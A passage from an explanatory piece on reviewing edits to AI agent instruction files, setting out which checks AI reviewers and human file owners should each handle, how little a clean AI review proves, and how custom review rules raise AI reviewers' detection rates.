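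| Work | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos, broken paths and mismatched versions | A script if possible, otherwise an AI reviewer | AI reviewers already raise these most |
| Running the commands in an edit and reporting the output | An AI reviewer with explicit directions | AI reviewers rarely run code on their own |
| Noticing that a code change has made an instruction outdated | An AI reviewer, on every code change | There is no instruction edit to prompt a person |
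| Checking claims about the project and looking for missing content | The file's owner | People raise these far more often |
| Deciding whether the rule should exist, and approving it | The file's owner | The answer depends on what the team wants |

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* lists the third task as a feature of Claude's reviews but gives no figures on how often it works. The feature would be valuable even if it worked only half the time.

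An owner should give almost no weight to an AI review that finds nothing wrong. If the reviewer catches 4% of faults, about 96% of faulty edits get a clean review. The 4% is only a rough proxy for a detection rate, but the true rate would have to be many times higher before a clean review was good evidence that an edit is sound.

The order of the two reviews probably matters too. The CRBugBench paper cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received an AI review shifted their attention to what it had flagged. They found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The owner can avoid some of this by writing down their own objections before reading the AI's comments. They should still have the output of commands from the start, because it is evidence rather than opinion.

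Owners can also pass some of their knowledge to the AI reviewer by writing review rules. In a test by OpenAI, Codex made 98% of the required findings with a repository's own review rules and 58.3% without them (Srikanth, 2026, *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*). Those rules concerned code, and OpenAI was testing its own product, so the gain for instruction edits could be much smaller. Srikanth recommends trying each rule on a change that breaks it, a similar change that doesn't, and an unrelated change.

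After the argument over the shop's test command, Mei could add a rule to the main branch:

```
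## Review guidelines
- If an edit changes a test command in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md,
  run the old and new commands and list the tests that no longer run.
```

The next time someone proposes a faster command, Jonas would start with the list of missing payment tests, but would still have to ask Mei when the server runs those tests and decide whether that is soon enough.
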